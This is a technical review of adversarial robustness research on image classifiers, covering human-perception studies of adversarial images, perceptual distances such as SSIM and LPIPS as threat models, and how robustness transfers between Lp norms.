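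Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p between 1 and 2. For each network, dataset and value of p, they chose a budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level, so that all the attacks were about equally effective. They then measured how sparse each change was (how far it was concentrated in a few values) and how smooth. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best balance between the two, with the best value about 1.3 for convolutional networks and often 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

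Duhme and colleagues' results don't conflict with the better fit of L3 in the behavioural study. Sen and colleagues asked which norm best predicts when people notice a given change, while Duhme and colleagues asked what kind of change an attack produces under each norm. Their results bear on visibility only if sparse, smooth changes are harder to see. That is uncertain, because smoothing can turn very fine noise into coarser patterns that the eye is more sensitive to.

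In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget but limited how much any single value could change, so attacks could no longer concentrate the budget on a few values. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained network, a limit of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, with a median of 97%. The largest change to any one value typically fell by 80%.

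Another comparison used limited and unlimited attacks with nearly the same L1 size. On ImageNet, limiting one attack reduced its largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 of the brightness range and raised the effective number of altered values from 215 to 1,770. Both versions fooled the network on most images. An L1 budget therefore does little to determine what the altered picture looks like.

On ImageNet, the limits also reduced LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features, by 68% for one attack and 38% for another. Shirian and colleagues treat this as evidence of lower measured distortion, but say it doesn't show that people can't see the changes.

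### Bounded changes that sway people

Whether people notice a change and whether it affects their judgement are separate questions. In three sets of experiments, changes computed from neural networks influenced what people reported seeing.

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white noise patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack had changed the picture's pixel values by up to 32 levels to push it towards the other label. The researchers computed this change against ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitated the blur at the edges of human vision.

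Visible noise alone makes a picture harder to recognise, so the control pictures had the attack's noise flipped upside down. Flipping kept the noise's size and texture, but the noise no longer lined up with the picture. On pictures of cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the attack than with the flipped noise, and 29 did worse with the attack than on clean pictures.

In another condition, neither of the labels offered was correct. The attack might change an image of an airplane by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and the participant had to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attack's target label more often than chance. Noise alone would not explain this, because it would not make one wrong label more likely than the other.

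*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the first effect. The team includes all seven of the earlier researchers, and its first experiment has the same design, perturbation budget and numbers of participants. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with the flipped noise. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control.

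So a change of 32 levels affects what people see when they are in a hurry, and it may have some effect even when they aren't. But this is a large budget, twice the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues chose and four times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Elsayed and colleagues chose it to be noticeable. Borji finds the result less surprising for that reason, calls the effects small, and asks for more controls and replications.

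There is also evidence that experiments of this kind can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement on adversarial images was weak and varied widely. Much of the agreement seemed to come from people guessing, using superficial features such as colour and the few answers available. Agreement fell to near chance when these factors were controlled for.

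The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues address several of these objections. They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and set no time limit. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, so the picture's original content could not favour either, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants.

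In one comparison, the picture already showed the object in question, and one version was changed towards that class while the other was changed away from it. In another, one version was changed towards a new class and the other had the same change flipped left to right. The third compared changes towards two different classes. Participants might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and the researchers could then check whether the answers changed when the question named the other class.

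Averaged over the budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the budget. At 2 levels, it was small but statistically reliable. In the two-class experiment, people's choices matched the attack 52% of the time at that budget, compared with 50% by chance. The choices of a network not used to make the attack matched it 85.3% of the time.

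If people could not distinguish the two pictures, their choices would be 50–50. The 52% means that they picked up some information about the change, even if few of them could have pointed to it. Asking people whether they notice a change is therefore a less sensitive test than making them choose between two images.

Participants made relatively few mistakes when labelling single pictures, even at a budget of 16 levels. Changes within these budgets hardly affected which object people saw, but they did slightly affect how people compared two almost identical pictures. Robust accuracy depends on labels, so the finding does little to undermine the benchmark, but it contradicts the stronger claim that changes of this size have no effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use a weak effect on a very large scale, for instance to make a politician's photograph look more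 trustworthy, but they did not test this.

They also found that, at a fixed L∞ budget, it matters which model is used to make the change. In a further experiment at 16 levels, people were asked which version of a picture looked more like the target class, and they chose the one changed with a transformer more often than the one changed with a convolutional network. The transformer's changes contained more edges, which often followed the edges in the picture.

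Gaziv and colleagues got much larger effects by making their changes with adversarially trained networks. Their main network was trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 3, and they used it to make changes of up to 30 to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They had estimated that random noise up to that size does not affect which object people see. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as "bird" or "crab".

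When the attack aimed only to move the picture away from its original category, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The 90% figure changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The targeted attack's success rate was only slightly lower, at 55%, on pictures collected from the internet and social media.

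Changes of the same L2 size made with a normally trained network had almost no effect on people. So at an L2 distance of 30, the share of people who change their answer can be close to zero or about 90%, depending on the direction of the change. This is the clearest evidence against using pixel distance to predict human judgement. It is also consistent with Addepalli's account of why attacks on robust networks produce features of the other class.

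However, the budget, an L2 change of 30, was ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 3. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20 levels. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence that changes within the usual budget alter anyone's answer. At 30, most people gave the altered picture a new label, so both the first and second premises of the security argument fail there.

### Budgets too small to see

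Defenders of pixel norms can reply that these objections don't matter if the budget is small enough. With a limit of 1/255, each pixel value changes by at most one brightness level, and people will hardly ever see the difference, however the attacker arranges the changes. Duhme and colleagues assume that small changes are imperceptible. Elsayed and colleagues call the change to Goodfellow's panda imperceptible because it is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

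A norm can define a useful threat model without ranking all changes as people would, as long as its ball contains only changes that people can't see. A small enough L∞ or L2 ball meets this condition almost completely. One minor exception is that a difference of one intensity level can sometimes show up as faint bands in a smooth sky. An L∞ budget of 2/255 is already enough to make ordinary networks misclassify images.

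L0 is different because even its smallest budget lets the attacker change one value as much as the range allows. Many participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues missed a change of 128 levels to a single red value in a large photograph, but a stray white pixel on the black background of a 28 by 28 digit would be much easier to spot.

The reply works only for budgets of one or perhaps two pixel levels, and most published results use larger ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST, someone defending the threat model has to make the weaker claim that the changes are inconspicuous. None of these experiments tested whether people become suspicious of an altered picture when they see it alone. A budget of 1/255 also excludes nearly every small rotation or shift of a photograph, although a viewer without the original would have no reason to suspect that the picture had been changed.

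## Perceptual distances as a replacement

If pixel norms match human vision poorly, an obvious remedy is to keep the ball but define it with a different distance. A distance that matched people's labels exactly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, but a threat model does not need an exact match. The new balls only have to contain more of the changes that people overlook, and fewer of the changes that alter the true label, than Lp balls do.

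### Structural similarity

An early candidate was the structural similarity index, SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, based on the idea that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, however brightly it is lit. SSIM compares small patches at the same place in two images. It compares their average brightness, their contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values), and how well their patterns of light and dark match once brightness and contrast are removed. In the usual formula, contrast and pattern share the second factor:

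$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, and σ with two subscripts is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for a whole picture is the average of its patch scores, and identical pictures score 1.

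Brightening a patch evenly changes only its mean. If the mean rises from 100 to 114.5 levels, the first factor is about 0.99 and the second stays at 1. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210, or a typical change of 14.5 levels per pixel. The SSIM score was 0.99 for an even shift in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for blurring and 0.69 for heavy compression. All five versions are at the same L2 distance from the original, so SSIM distinguishes changes that L2 distance cannot.

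SSIM can also be badly wrong. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, and 0.95 between two portraits with different people's faces. Adding random noise to the same originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, although the noisy pictures still showed the original subjects. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36. Any SSIM limit loose enough to allow the noisy animal would also allow the different animal, and a limit that allowed the rotated horse would allow all the other pictures too. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

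### LPIPS

The most widely used learned distance is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares the values that two images produce inside a neural network, usually the classifier AlexNet:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers. A layer's output is a grid, with a list of numbers at each position that records how strongly the layer responds to various patterns there.
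2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply the differences by a set of weights, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, let *a* stand for the scaled lists, *v* for the weights and *n* for the number of positions in a layer *k*, and let ⊙ multiply two lists entry by entry:

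$$d(x,y)^2 = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \big\| v_k \odot [a_{k,i}(x) - a_{k,i}(y)] \big\|^2$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements, but the distance also works well with every weight set to 1. They collected 484,000 judgements on 64-by-64-pixel patches distorted by noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. In most trials, people saw an original and two distorted versions and chose which version was closer to the original.

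Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, report how well several distances agree with those choices:

| Measure | All 36,344 comparisons | The 12,227 on which people were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% | 92.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. No measure could reach 100% in the first column, because people often disagreed. LPIPS is clearly the best of the three, while SSIM is barely better than L2.

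People's judgements of similarity may not fit any distance, however. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether the viewer is attending to colour or shape. They used small patches partly to avoid this problem, so the scores mostly reflect low-level appearance rather than what a whole picture shows. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that a better classifier can give a worse distance, and proposes a distance that uses no deep network.

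### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a threat model on LPIPS. Ideally, they wanted to allow every change that people can't perceive. Since nobody can compute that set, they allowed every change within a fixed LPIPS distance:

$$f(x') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here φ(x) is a list of all the scaled values from the network, so the ball is an ordinary L2 ball in the space of those values. In pixel space, it has a complicated shape that differs from image to image.

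This makes attacks harder to compute. In an L∞ ball, the best small step is the sign of the gradient. In an LPIPS ball, the size of a step depends on how the network behind φ responds to it. The first of Laidlaw's two attacks treats φ as linear near the current image, solves approximately for the best step, and then moves the image approximately back into the ball. The second, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

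$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'),y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\right)$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it. The attack tries different values of λ until it finds a misclassified image inside the ball.

Perceptual adversarial training solves the same min-max problem as Mądry's method, but with an LPIPS ball as the allowed set. It generates training images with a faster version of the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) that doesn't search over the penalty weight λ or project the final image back into the ball, so some training images lie outside it. The network that computes the LPIPS features φ can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier being trained. If it is the classifier, the ball changes shape during training.

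Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human vision by collecting about 14,000 judgements on pairs of original and attacked pictures. People saw each picture for one second and answered "same" or "different". LPIPS with AlexNet correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how often people answered "different", and L2 distance did worse than LPIPS with an untrained network. The correlation is between averages for each kind of attack, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS ranks individual pictures. The study supports the premise that people don't notice changes within the ball, but it doesn't test whether those changes preserve the true label, because participants weren't asked what the pictures showed.

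The main experiment used ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, and five kinds of attack, set to strengths at which people noticed the changes about equally often. The attacks were L∞ changes, L2 changes, changes to the data in a JPEG file, slight warping, and recolouring. The "all five" row gives the share of images on which all the attacks failed.

| Test | L∞ training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
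|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ attack | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 attack | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG attack | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it did far better than L2 training against the whole set. The gain came from the warping and recolouring attacks, while accuracy was slightly lower on unaltered images and against the other three attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally noticeable changes of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances. An Lp ball large enough to cover all these changes would be too large to train on.

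On CIFAR-10, a network trained perceptually scored 27.8% on the combined test, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of several attacks at each step. Perceptual training took about a quarter of the time, but accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

LPA, which searches the kind of ball the network trained on, left only 2.4% of images correctly classified (last row of the table). The 32.5% figure is therefore good evidence about five particular attacks, but the network is not robust throughout the LPIPS ball.

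### Small changes that fool the distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small pixel changes can fool neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu took the 11,303 comparisons in which LPIPS matched a unanimous human judgment, then altered the closer of the two distorted patches to make LPIPS rank it as the more distant one. Changes of at most about 4 brightness levels were enough in 78% of cases. The same attack reversed 54% of SSIM's correct rankings and only 24% of L2's.

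Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the LPIPS rankings. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that people would not notice these changes. That is plausible for the 4-level changes, but one altered pixel in a 64-by-64 patch could be easy to spot.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for small L∞ changes that produce a large LPIPS distance. With a budget of 0.05, they pushed nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5, the point at which people can see a change, according to their reading of Laidlaw's study. They call the changes nearly imperceptible. But 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, and people in the experiment by Sen and colleagues noticed some attack noise at about 4. A careful viewer might well see these changes too, so the result is weaker evidence against LPIPS than it first appears.

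Ghazanfari and colleagues then used adversarial training to fit more stable weights, and called the result R-LPIPS. It agreed with human choices about as often as LPIPS on most kinds of distortion. When they attacked Laidlaw's CIFAR-10 networks within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.3%, compared with between 2.1% and 26.6% for an LPIPS distance of 0.5. The two balls aren't the same size, though. R-LPIPS gave much smaller distances for the same pictures in the earlier test, so a limit of 0.5 may allow much larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that the altered pictures look unchanged, but they didn't test this with participants.

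For a threat model, it matters whether the distance is too large or too small. These experiments mostly show LPIPS overestimating small changes, which puts some invisible changes outside the ball. An attacker could use those changes against a network that is robust inside it. Underestimating changes would let visible ones into the ball, and an attack that searches the ball would tend to find them. Laidlaw's study is somewhat reassuring about this second error because it included pictures made by both perceptual attacks.

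### Optimisation and proof

Projecting an attack into an L∞ ball takes one clipping operation. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, point out that nobody can clip an image strictly to an SSIM or LPIPS limit in this way. Laidlaw's attacks instead use repeated approximations, each of which requires further passes through a network. This makes a failed attack harder to interpret, because the search may have missed an adversarial image. For example, on the network in the last column of the table, Laidlaw's first attack left 29.2% accuracy, while LPA left 2.4% at the same limit.

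Certificates are possible, at least for a special kind of classifier. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) learned reference points, or prototypes, for each class in the space of AlexNet's values, and gave each image the label of its nearest prototype. Suppose the nearest correct prototype is at a distance of 1.0 and the nearest wrong one at 1.6. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by *r* brings the wrong prototype no closer than 1.6 − *r* and pushes the correct one no further than 1.0 + *r*, so the label can't change while *r* is below 0.3. They tightened this bound using the fact that each scaled list of values has a fixed norm.

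Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under LPIPS. They contrast this with Laidlaw's most robust network, which kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack. But L∞ changes of 1/255 cut their classifier's accuracy to 49%, 4/255 to 2%, and 8/255 to zero, probably because tiny pixel changes can move an image far enough in AlexNet's feature space to leave the certified ball.

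A classifier can therefore be provably robust under a perceptual distance and still fail on changes of a single brightness level. Voráček and Hein conclude that it is still unknown whether robustness under LPIPS carries over to other threat models. Laidlaw's good results on the five attacks may be due as much to the training method as to the distance.

### Distance towards other classes

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, gave up on measuring similarity. They score a change by how far it moves an image towards pictures of other classes, which they call its projected displacement. For an image *x* and a training image *z* with a different label, the unsafe direction *u* is the direction from *x* to *z*. The threat of a change δ is

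$$d_{PD}(x,\delta) = \max_{z} \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|z-x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{z-x}{\|z-x\|_2}$$

The numerator is the distance that δ covers in the direction of *z*. With the default β of 1/2, the threat reaches 1 when δ covers half the distance to *z*. Suppose *z* is 10 units away and δ is 6 units long. If δ points straight at *z*, its threat is 6/5, or 1.2. At an angle of 60 degrees, the threat is 0.6, and if δ is at a right angle or points away, the threat is 0. Random noise usually has a low threat because it is nearly at right angles to every unsafe direction.

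The ideal formula would use the true boundary of the image's class in every direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that any change of label would then have a threat of at least 1, so a classifier that always agreed with people would never be penalized for changing its label. That version requires knowing the true label of every possible image. The practical version uses 50 representative training images from each class, which gives each ImageNet image 49,950 unsafe directions, 50 for each of the other 999 classes.

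Each direction imposes one linear limit on δ, so the allowed set is convex and has an efficient projection. This is an advantage over LPIPS, and so is needing no similarity judgements. The method can also ignore changes to the background, or treat confusing two breeds of dog as less serious than confusing a dog with a fire engine.

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They treated all of these changes as safe, and the differences between pairs of pictures with different labels as unsafe. Many safe changes were as large in L∞ as the unsafe ones, so no L∞ limit could separate the two groups. Projected displacement separated most of the safe changes from the unsafe ones, about as well as DreamSim, a recent learned distance tuned on human judgements. One of its mistakes was a motion-blurred picture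 that kept its true label but scored 1.30, above the suggested limit of 1.

However, replacing a whole picture with an unrelated one is an easy case of an unsafe change, and the method looks weak on the harder case of small edits that alter the label. In Tramèr's example, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch was an L2 change of 19. Even if that change pointed directly at a training image at the typical ImageNet distance of about 130, its threat would be only 19/65, or 0.29. The threat could reach 1 only if one of the chosen training images of another class were within a distance of 38. The score thus depends on whether the training data include a picture close to the edited one.

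They also re-scored six ImageNet models from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then shrank each perturbation until its projected displacement was also within a limit. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the weakest model's from 4% to 17%. Part of this rise comes from the method, because shrinking a finished attack weakens it. Their combined test also limits the threat to 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the value of 1 that marks a possible change of label. They acknowledge that attacks designed for the new limit would probably give lower accuracies.

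### Perceptual measures in recent work

Other recent work mostly uses perceptual measures to shape or describe attacks that are still based on Lp methods. Nafi's attack, DASH, runs ten existing attacks, nearly all designed for Lp limits, and takes a weighted average of the images they produce. It then feeds that average into another round, usually for three rounds in total. It learns the weights by minimising the network's confidence in the true label plus a penalty for low SSIM.

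Nafi and colleagues report that DASH succeeded on 97.6% of images against a CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson's team, with an average SSIM of 0.94, versus 73.2% and 0.88 for AutoAttack. At the standard budget of 8/255, however, AutoAttack had defeated the Bartoldson team's best network on only about 26% of test images, so Nafi's tests probably allowed larger changes. The success rates can't be compared with leaderboard results. The tests also measured visual quality only with computed metrics, including SSIM, which DASH had optimised. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack had a slightly higher SSIM than DASH on this network, at 0.95, while AdvAD, a recent attack designed to look natural, scored only 0.84.

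Shirian and colleagues likewise used LPIPS in 2026 only to describe their capped L1 attacks. None of these measures has replaced the Lp ball in the main benchmarks. The adversarially trained models that Bunzel counted on RobustBench's norm tracks that year were all under L∞ or L2, and both Muthukumar and Nafi took their test models from that leaderboard. A benchmark based on LPIPS would also need a specific network, weights and limit, and those choices would have to be justified, which the choice of 8/255 never was.

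## Whether robustness to one norm carries over to other changes

The third premise in the argument for the ball is that a defence trained against changes inside it also helps against changes outside it. Geometry guarantees a little of this transfer. Any further transfer depends on what the network learned, so researchers have to measure it.

### What one ball guarantees about another

A classifier that is right everywhere in one ball is also right everywhere in any smaller ball that fits inside. Take two norms with p < q and images with *d* values. The Lq ball of radius ε contains the Lp ball of the same radius, and the Lp ball of radius ε contains the Lq ball of radius

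$$\frac{\varepsilon}{d^{\,1/p-1/q}}$$

For CIFAR-10, with *d* = 3,072, perfect robustness in the ball on the left guarantees only the following:

| Robust throughout | Guaranteed L∞ | Guaranteed L2 | Guaranteed L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 of 7.84 | 0.65/255 | 0.14 | 7.84 |

A network that is perfectly robust to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 could still fail at an L2 distance of 0.032, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit, because changing a single value by 0.032 leaves the L-infinity ball. Robustness within the L-infinity and L2 balls doesn't guarantee robustness to L0 changes either, because changing one value from black to full brightness leaves both balls.

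Attacks bounded in one norm do find adversarial images outside the ball of another. In their 2019 work on provable robustness, Croce and Hein ran L1-bounded and L∞-bounded attacks on ordinary networks for four datasets. None of the adversarial images from either attack lay in the other attack's ball.

### Mądry's MNIST network outside its ball

The network that Mądry's lab trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3 was the obvious one to test because its robustness inside the ball had held up well. Sharma and Chen attacked it without using its parameters. They trained three undefended networks of the same design, computed images that fooled all three, and tested those images on Mądry's network. Their attack penalised the L1 and L2 size of a change but did not limit how much any single pixel could change.

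At one setting, 94.5% of Sharma and Chen's attacks succeeded, with an average L1 size of 34, enough to turn 34 pixels from black to white. The L∞ attack they compared it with had to be allowed to change each pixel by 0.8 to succeed almost every time, and its average L1 size was then 270. Sharma and Chen judged by eye that their images were much less distorted. But 34 pixels is about as many as Sharif's team needed to turn one digit into another by hand, so these changes are not tiny. At a gentler setting, with an average L1 size of 19, the success rate was 40%.

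Retraining the network on a larger L∞ ball did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen used the same method with a radius of 0.4, the network's accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits, which is what a network scores if it answers "1" every time.

Schott and colleagues attacked the network directly and with smaller budgets. The table includes their own models, ABS and Binary ABS.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Mądry's network | ABS | Binary ABS |
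|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L2 of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L0 of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training against L∞ perturbations made Mądry's MNIST network somewhat more robust to L2 perturbations but less robust to L0 perturbations, which are measured by the number of pixels changed. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits, compared with nine pixels for an ordinary network.

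An attack that uses only a network's predictions, not its gradients, found adversarial examples for Mądry's network at a median L2 distance of 1.4. This weakness was easy to miss because gradient-based L2 attacks left the network with an accuracy of 88% or more, and Mądry's paper had reported a median distance above 5.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traced this to the network's thresholding of dark pixels. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a black pixel above the threshold by using much of the perturbation budget on it. But the gradient below the threshold is zero, so gradient-based attacks tend to miss such changes.

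Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, dropped the limit on the size of the change and required only that the digit stay recognisable. They defined the background as every pixel more than two steps away from any bright pixel, and let the attack change the background freely. Mądry's network got 0% of the digits right. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, trying new angles until the network misclassified it. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

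The background changes were so large in every norm that any ball that included them would also contain images of other digits. No improvement in robustness within Lp balls could therefore have covered them. But nobody had trained the network for such changes, and its reliance on thresholding makes it unusual. The result shows that robustness within a ball can fail to carry over to other changes, but not how often this happens.

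### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a better training method could always deliver both kinds of robustness. They found a simple task in which none can. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

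Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but their sum is informative. With *d* = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. The sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the correct label about 98% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands every L∞ change below 1. An L1 attacker can defeat it by changing that feature by little more than 1. A classifier that uses the sum typically withstands L1 changes of up to about 200, but an L∞ attacker can defeat it by shifting every weak feature by 2η, or 0.04.

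Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 reverses the strong feature of a positive example. The result has a strong feature typical of the negative class and weak features typical of the positive class. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can produce exactly the same distribution by raising all the weak features of a negative example. The first example should still get the label +1 and the second −1, but no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, no better than one that always gives the same answer.

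Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. They arranged the features in a grid, so that a shift moves the strong feature to one of *N* places. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all those places, but it must then rely on the weak features.

The proof shows that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that one occurs with real images. Experiments have to measure how large the conflict is on real data.

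### The cost of training on several norms

Tramèr and Boneh measured it by running several attacks on each training image and training on whichever one did the most damage. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where the last column counts only images that withstood both attacks:

| Training | Clean | L∞ of 4/255 | L1 of 7.84 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
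| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L∞ and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against L1 changes gave more robustness to L∞ changes than geometry guarantees. Being robust throughout the L1 ball ensures robustness to L∞ changes only up to 0.65/255, yet the L1-trained network classified more than half the images correctly at 4/255. Robustness from L∞ training carried over much less well to L1 changes.

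If robustness to one attack didn't conflict with robustness to the other, a single network could withstand both on 66.2% of images, the lower of the scores achieved by networks trained on just one attack. Joint training fell about five points short of that, with little effect on clean accuracy. On MNIST, joint training on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks reached only 52.4% out of a possible 71.8%, partly because the network had again learned thresholding, which kept the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding its weaknesses.

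*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found a conflict between norms. Robust accuracy fell when the attacks spanned L1, L2 and L∞, although more training data reduced the error. Shirian and colleagues also tested L∞-trained networks, capping how much an L1 attack could change any one value. One standard L1 attack kept 95% of its successes only without a cap. This fits the geometry, since L∞ training covers small changes spread over many values but not large ones. But Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack still kept 95% with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the pattern depends on the attack.

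Joint training also leaves a gap, because an attacker can mix two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh combined part of the allowed rotation and shift with part of the L∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy by only three points. For a linear score, this mixture doesn't help the attacker, because half of one attack plus half of another can't move the score further than the better attack alone.

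### A guarantee for every norm from L1 upwards

Croce and Hein looked for conditions under which two guarantees are enough to cover all norms with p of at least 1. They used the fact that many networks are linear in pieces. The common ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two behaviors, the network's scores are linear functions of the image. Each image therefore lies in a flat-sided region where the network is linear.

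For a correctly classified image, let ρ₁ be the L1 distance to the nearest side of its region or to the nearest decision boundary, whichever is closer. Let ρ∞ be the same distance in L∞. Croce and Hein's result implies that the smallest Lp change that can alter the answer is at least

$$\rho_1^{1/p}\,\rho_\infty^{1-1/p}$$

For p = 1 this gives ρ₁, and as p grows it approaches ρ∞. The number of pixels does not appear in it.

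The proof depends on linearity. A linear decision boundary is flat, so if the L1 ball and the L∞ ball lie on the same side of it, every point between them does too. At Croce and Hein's MNIST budgets, linearity raises the guaranteed L2 radius from 0.105 to about 0.32.

Croce and Hein then trained networks to push both kinds of boundary away from the training images. On MNIST, they certified 79.2% of the test images against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together, with clean accuracy of 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4%, at budgets of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L∞, but clean accuracy fell to 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network of the same kind. No earlier method they tried could certify more than 2% on either dataset.

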